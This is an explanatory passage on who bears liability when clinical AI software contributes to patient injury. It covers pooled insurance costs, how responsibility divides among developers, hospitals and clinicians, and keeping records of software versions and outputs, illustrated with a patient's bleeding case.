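Lawton and colleagues take up Smith and Fotheringham's proposal that clinicians and software companies pay into a common insurance scheme. If an AI contributed to ten injuries a year among 200,000 patients, at an average cost of £400,000 each, the scheme would need £4 million a year, or £20 per patient. If a bad update doubled the injuries, the cost would rise to £40 per patient, and a company that paid a large share would have a strong reason to fix the update. Patients could also receive compensation without having to prove which part of a complicated system failed.

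Insurance does not change the doctor's working conditions. Lawton and colleagues think she is in a poor position whenever the software gives her one recommendation to accept or reject, because she becomes a check on the machine and has less room to discuss what the patient wants. They prefer software that predicts the effect of each option, like the version that showed Peter's doctor the risks of stroke and bleeding. She would still be liable for the decision, but they argue that clinicians should be more comfortable accepting liability for a decision they understand and control. Improved product liability law would then deal with false predictions from the software.

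Another objection to pooling is that people may take less care when someone else pays. This is a reason to keep clinicians responsible for what they can control, and *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* divides responsibility on that basis. Developers would be responsible for stating the software's purpose and limits and for testing updates, hospitals for choosing, checking and monitoring it, and clinicians for interpreting its output in light of the patient's circumstances. In Peter's case, the company would be responsible for a wrong calculation of bleeding risk, the hospital for continuing to use the software after several similar bleeds, and his doctor for ignoring the ibuprofen he had told her about.

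All three could fail at once, and a court would then need to know who did what. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review of legal and ethical questions, recommends that when the software's output materially affects care, the record should include the software's version, its relevant inputs and output, and the clinician's interpretation. This is meant to let people reconstruct the decision, not to make doctors write defensive notes about every alert. If the company had updated the software since Peter's bleed and nobody had recorded the earlier version, his lawyers might be unable to show what advice his doctor had received.
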